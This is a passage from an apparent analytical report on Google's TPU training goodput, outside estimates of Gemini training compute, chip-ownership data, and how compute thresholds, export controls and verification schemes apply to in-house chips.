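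The gap between the two runs is therefore closer to eight percentage points than to four. Hardware explains only part of it, since suspected corruption led to replays of just 0.25% of steps. Most of the 4.5% probably came from engineers going back to fix problems with the model's training. The 93.4% figure is therefore a fairer measure of how well Google handles broken machines. 89% is a better estimate of how much computing went into the finished model, though it is still slightly high because it counts the periods with a missing slice as if every chip were working.

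Google also uses "goodput" in other ways. Vahdat writes that Google "engineered" TPU 8t "to target" over 97% goodput, which is a design goal, not a measurement from a training run. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues split goodput into three parts across Google's whole TPU fleet. Scheduling goodput is how much of the time a job has all its chips at once, runtime goodput is how much of that time it makes progress, and program goodput is how efficiently the compiled program uses the chips. They report scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size. This isn't the share of time spent training, since a job with 95% scheduling goodput and 95% runtime goodput would make progress only about 90% of the time.

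For comparison with GPUs, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent run in unusual detail. Reflection AI trained Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. Its definition of goodput is close to the Gemini 1.0 definition, with the time spent on steps that remain in the final model's history divided by the total duration.

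| Run or system | Goodput | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, largest job | 97% | Time on useful new steps |
| Gemini 2.5 | 93.4% | Time computing, including repeated steps |
| Gemini 2.5, adjusted | about 89% | Time computing, without replays and rollbacks |
| TPU 8t | over 97% | Productive compute time (design target) |
| Beam, whole run | 77.0% | Time on steps kept in the final model |
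| Beam, last fifth of steps | 92.3% | Time on steps kept in the final model |

The 77.0% is lower partly because Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days and counted that time as lost. Leaving it out raises the figure to about 83%. The run also had 103 recoveries, one every 4.7 hours on average. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes, similar to Google's delay before elasticity. If all 103 had taken that long, they would have totaled about 17 hours, only a fifth of the remaining 3.3 days of lost time. The rest must have come from longer outages and from repeating steps, since Beam's trainer restarted from checkpoints it saved every 250 steps.

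Beam also ran slowly after each restart, which goodput doesn't measure. The GPUs took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. These slowdowns cut the average pace of the whole run by about a seventh. Google doesn't report whether its TPU jobs have a similar slowdown, and its goodput figures would not show one.

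The table does not show that TPUs are more reliable than GPUs. Before the last fifth of Beam's training steps, Reflection AI relaunched the job with better hardware checks, retuned alerts and a different checkpoint schedule. Goodput then rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, although the job used the same kind of chips and still restarted from checkpoints. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% "effective training time" for Meta's job with about 32,000 GPUs, which also restarted from checkpoints.

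## Estimating and governing Google's compute from outside

Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 give goodput figures but not the total amount of computing in either run. Outsiders estimate it with a short formula:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic while it runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how this research group fills in its database of AI models, puts it at 30 to 50% for large distributed runs. At 40%, a TPUv4 pod performs 4,096 × 275 trillion × 0.4, or about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Over a day that comes to 3.9 × 10^22. The same sum with the BF16 peaks that Jouppi and colleagues list gives the time one pod would need to reach 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the two amounts that matter most in current law:

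| Days for one pod at 40% utilization | TPUv4 | TPUv5p | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 257 | 70 | 14 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,569 | 704 | 136 |

Ten pods would take a tenth of the time.

For Gemini 2.5, Google's report settles the peak speed of each pod but none of the other inputs. The run used at least two pods, and the other limits below are guesses:

| Input | Low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
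| TPUv5p pods | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Days | 30 | 120 | 4 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Training FLOP | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 | 33 |

Utilization contributes the least uncertainty to the estimate. Goodput barely affects it, since the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the unknown chip generation adds another factor of about five in uncertainty, or ten if Google trained in 8-bit numbers on Ironwood.

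Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data, as roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. The factor of six comes from the operations per parameter for each training token, about two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count. A model with 100 billion of these active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method when it can use it, because it doesn't require guessing hardware utilization. But Google doesn't publish parameter or token counts for its larger Gemini models.

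### Epoch AI's estimates for Gemini

Epoch AI's best-known compute estimate for a Gemini model is for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is now three generations old. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI puts Ultra at 5 × 10^25 and labels the estimate "low-precision". At 40% utilization, that is about 1,280 pod-days on TPUv4, equivalent to ten pods running for about four months.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining what it knew about the hardware with an estimate from test scores. For each benchmark, it plotted the scores of models whose training compute is known, fitted an S-shaped curve, and read off how much compute a model with Ultra's score would have needed. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Llama 3 405B at 2.6 × 10^25, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25, and overestimated DeepSeek-V2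 more than fourfold. A threefold error would still leave Ultra above 10^25, but it could put Ultra on either side of 10^26.

The estimate of Gemini 1.5 Pro's training compute, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is based only on test scores. Epoch AI gives no number for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model whose extra computation while answering raises its scores without any extra training. Epoch AI judges that the model probably passed 10^25 FLOP, because it was likely built on a base model at least as capable as 1.5 Pro and Google had the hardware, but calls this judgment "speculative".

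The list dates from mid-2025, before Gemini 3 and 4. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page scores the model at 153 on a general capability index, the highest of 147 models at its release, but nobody can confidently convert that score into FLOP, for the same reason as with Gemini 2.5. Google has hinted at Gemini 4's size. *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026) quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai saying in July that the next generation would need "much larger base models".

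### Chips that never reach the open market

Forecasters also want to know how much computing power the whole industry has, since that limits how large future training runs can be. Nvidia's sales are the easiest evidence because the company reports them every quarter. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up only a little over 60% of the total, and that Google's and Amazon's own chips make up much of the rest. A forecast based on Nvidia alone therefore starts too low and gets the growth rate wrong whenever Nvidia's share changes. The error is worst for Google, which gets around three quarters of its computing power from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

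TPUs do leave a financial trace. Google develops them with the chip company Broadcom, which has them manufactured and sells them to Google. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts from Broadcom's accounts:

1. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025.
2. Custom processors made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion.
3. Google accounted for roughly 90% of the custom processors, or about $12 billion.
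4. Epoch AI divides this spending by an estimated price per chip, about $6,000 for TPUv5p and $12,000 for Ironwood. It gets the prices from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin.

The mix of TPU generations is the weakest part of the estimate because Google discloses little about it. At those prices, a dollar spent on Ironwood buys 2.5 times as much BF16 performance as a dollar spent on TPUv5p. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in January 2026, after advice from experts, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the mix and about Broadcom's margins. These changes raised its count of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

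To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU. An Ironwood chip counts as 2.3 H100s. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, which Epoch AI considers less of a problem for training than for running models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total and more than any other owner. TPUs account for almost 4 million of them, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

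Google uses much of that capacity for things other than Gemini training, including search, advertising and rentals to other companies. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, was using 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Its estimate for OpenAI was slightly higher, at 1.74 million, but the ranges overlap too much to rank the two companies. DeepMind's range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips. A few months earlier, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* had guessed that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. The September figure is about a third of the 5 million, though some of that 5 million had probably been delivered but not yet switched on.

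The estimate for DeepMind includes chips used for research and answering users as well as training, so it can only indicate how large a training run was possible. A tenth of those chips, running for 100 days at 40% utilization, would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google evidently had enough chips for a run of that size by the end of 2025, but the chip count doesn't show whether it carried one out.

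### What the law requires Google to report

Regulators can demand figures that outside researchers have to estimate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The model's technical documentation has to include the training compute and training time, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers can use the hardware formula above, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30%. This should be easy for Google, which has every input, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the result.

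California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Google, have the strictest duties. They must publish a safety framework, release a transparency report with each new frontier model, and send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law doesn't require them to disclose how many FLOPs they used. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses the 10^26 threshold. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

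A 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

One Ironwood pod passes the European compute threshold in two weeks, and ten pods pass the American one in the same time. A flagship model trained on several such pods for a few months will exceed both, whatever its exact total. Precise figures matter more for smaller models, such as Gemini's Flash versions, which could fall above or below a threshold.

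### Whether in-house chips make oversight harder

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can keep chips from particular users, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Chips are also easy to count, and only a handful of companies make them. Among other measures, the paper proposes an international registry that would record each transfer of an advanced chip.

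TPUs depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia's chips, so a registry that began at the factory would cover them as easily as GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced production at roughly 90%, and virtually all high-end AI chips use its packaging technology. The high-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A registry that began with sales to AI developers would miss every TPU that Google kept. A government could also check Broadcom's sales to Google and the customs entries for imported chips, but most of those records are private.

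Detection is harder once the chips are in use. Google can spread a training run over several sites whose other TPUs are serving search or cloud customers, so a satellite image or an electricity bill would not reveal which chips belong to the run. The revoked executive order required companies to report any computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second, but it counted only machines in a single data center. Five Ironwood pods would exceed that limit in BF16 if they were in one building, but not if they were divided between two sites, even if they trained one model together. The order's separate rule for training runs would still have covered them, but it relied on the company to report the run's total compute.

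On the other hand, Google is a large public company that regulators can locate and question under threat of penalties. This would be far harder with an unknown buyer who acquired GPUs through intermediaries. In-house chips therefore weaken independent checking much more than they weaken a government's legal power over the developer.

Hooker (2024) criticizes compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and algorithms let smaller models match larger ones, and a model can perform better by using more compute when it answers. Epoch AI encountered this last effect when it could not infer Gemini 2.5 Pro's training compute from its benchmark scores. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using a measure of risk that combines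 several factors.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) responds to this kind of objection by defending a threshold as a first filter, which picks out models for closer examination and leaves the judgment of risk to later tests. This is a good defense of the European rule, because a developer whose model crosses the line can still argue that it poses no systemic risk. The threshold would still need updates, since Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to either raise any fixed line or cope with a growing number of models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts how many models will cross 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by 2028, but its main source is Epoch AI's database, so its forecasts inherit the uncertainty about closed models.

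### TPUs in other companies' hands

Google has long rented TPUs to cloud customers, but Ironwood is the first generation that outside companies can also buy. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buy over 400,000 TPUs and rent over 600,000 more from Google. If all are Ironwood chips, they come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly one and a half times what Epoch AI thinks DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic's use of TPUs to exceed DeepMind's by 2029.

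Meta has a cloud deal with Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was also in talks to install TPUs in its own data centers from 2027. In remarks quoted by Haranas, Pichai said in July that Google was increasingly looking at placing TPUs in customers' or other companies' data centers, and gave a project with the investment firm Blackstone as an example.

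Because of these deals, more TPUs appear in contracts and company accounts, but the deals also complicate the estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership has so far credited every TPU to Google. Epoch AI plans to revisit this as Broadcom begins selling to Anthropic, since the current method would overstate Google's share and understate Anthropic's. Google keeps the TPUs it rents out and can see how many each customer uses. When a customer owns the chips and runs them in its own building, a regulator must track another company and another site.

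US export controls depend on a chip's performance and destination, so they apply to TPUs on the same terms as to GPUs. The main test multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operand. Data center chips that score 4,800 or more are controlled. TPUv5p scores 459 × 16 = 7,344, and Ironwood scores 36,912. TPUv4 falls just short at 4,400, but it is probably controlled under a separate test of performance per square millimeter.

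In January 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its policy on chip sales to China, agreeing to consider individual applications for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Ironwood exceeds both limits. Google would also need a license to ship Ironwood chips to its own data center in China. The department has long held that remote access to a chip is not in itself an export, so the controls restrict Google's traditional business of renting TPUs less than its new business of selling them.

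### Checking a developer's claims about a run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify a developer's reports. Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, including data, settings and saved copies of the model. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

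Google built deterministic replay to catch faulty chips, but it would also make the last step much easier, because repeating a computation on TPUs should give exactly the same result. On hardware whose results vary slightly from run to run, inspectors must decide how much difference to allow, and a dishonest developer could hide changes within that margin.

An exact match requires the same kind of chip, the same compiled program and the same division of work, because rounding depends on the order in which chips add their numbers. Until recently, inspectors would have had to repeat the steps on machines that Google controlled. Now that Google sells Ironwood, they could in principle use their own chips, but they would still need access to Google's training data and parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets. Replay can confirm only that a recorded step is genuine. A developer could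 leave other steps out of the record and run them on chips the inspectors don't know about, so Shavit's scheme also needs an accurate count of chips.

A root of trust could help protect the logs. This is a small, tamper-resistant part of a chip that holds a secret key, checks the chip's software at startup and signs statements about what is running. Google's slides on Ironwood list one. A signature from a TPU would assure a cloud customer that nobody had altered the machine. But it wouldn't assure a regulator that Google was telling the truth, because Google designs the chip, writes the software and controls the keys. To give a regulator that assurance, an outside party would have to inspect the design and take part in issuing the keys.

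*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining security features on chips with separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that no single safeguard has to be perfect. The separate devices suit TPUs best, since inspectors could build them without relying on Google's design. Some of the proposed technology does not exist yet, and engineers would have to test it against determined attempts to cheat.
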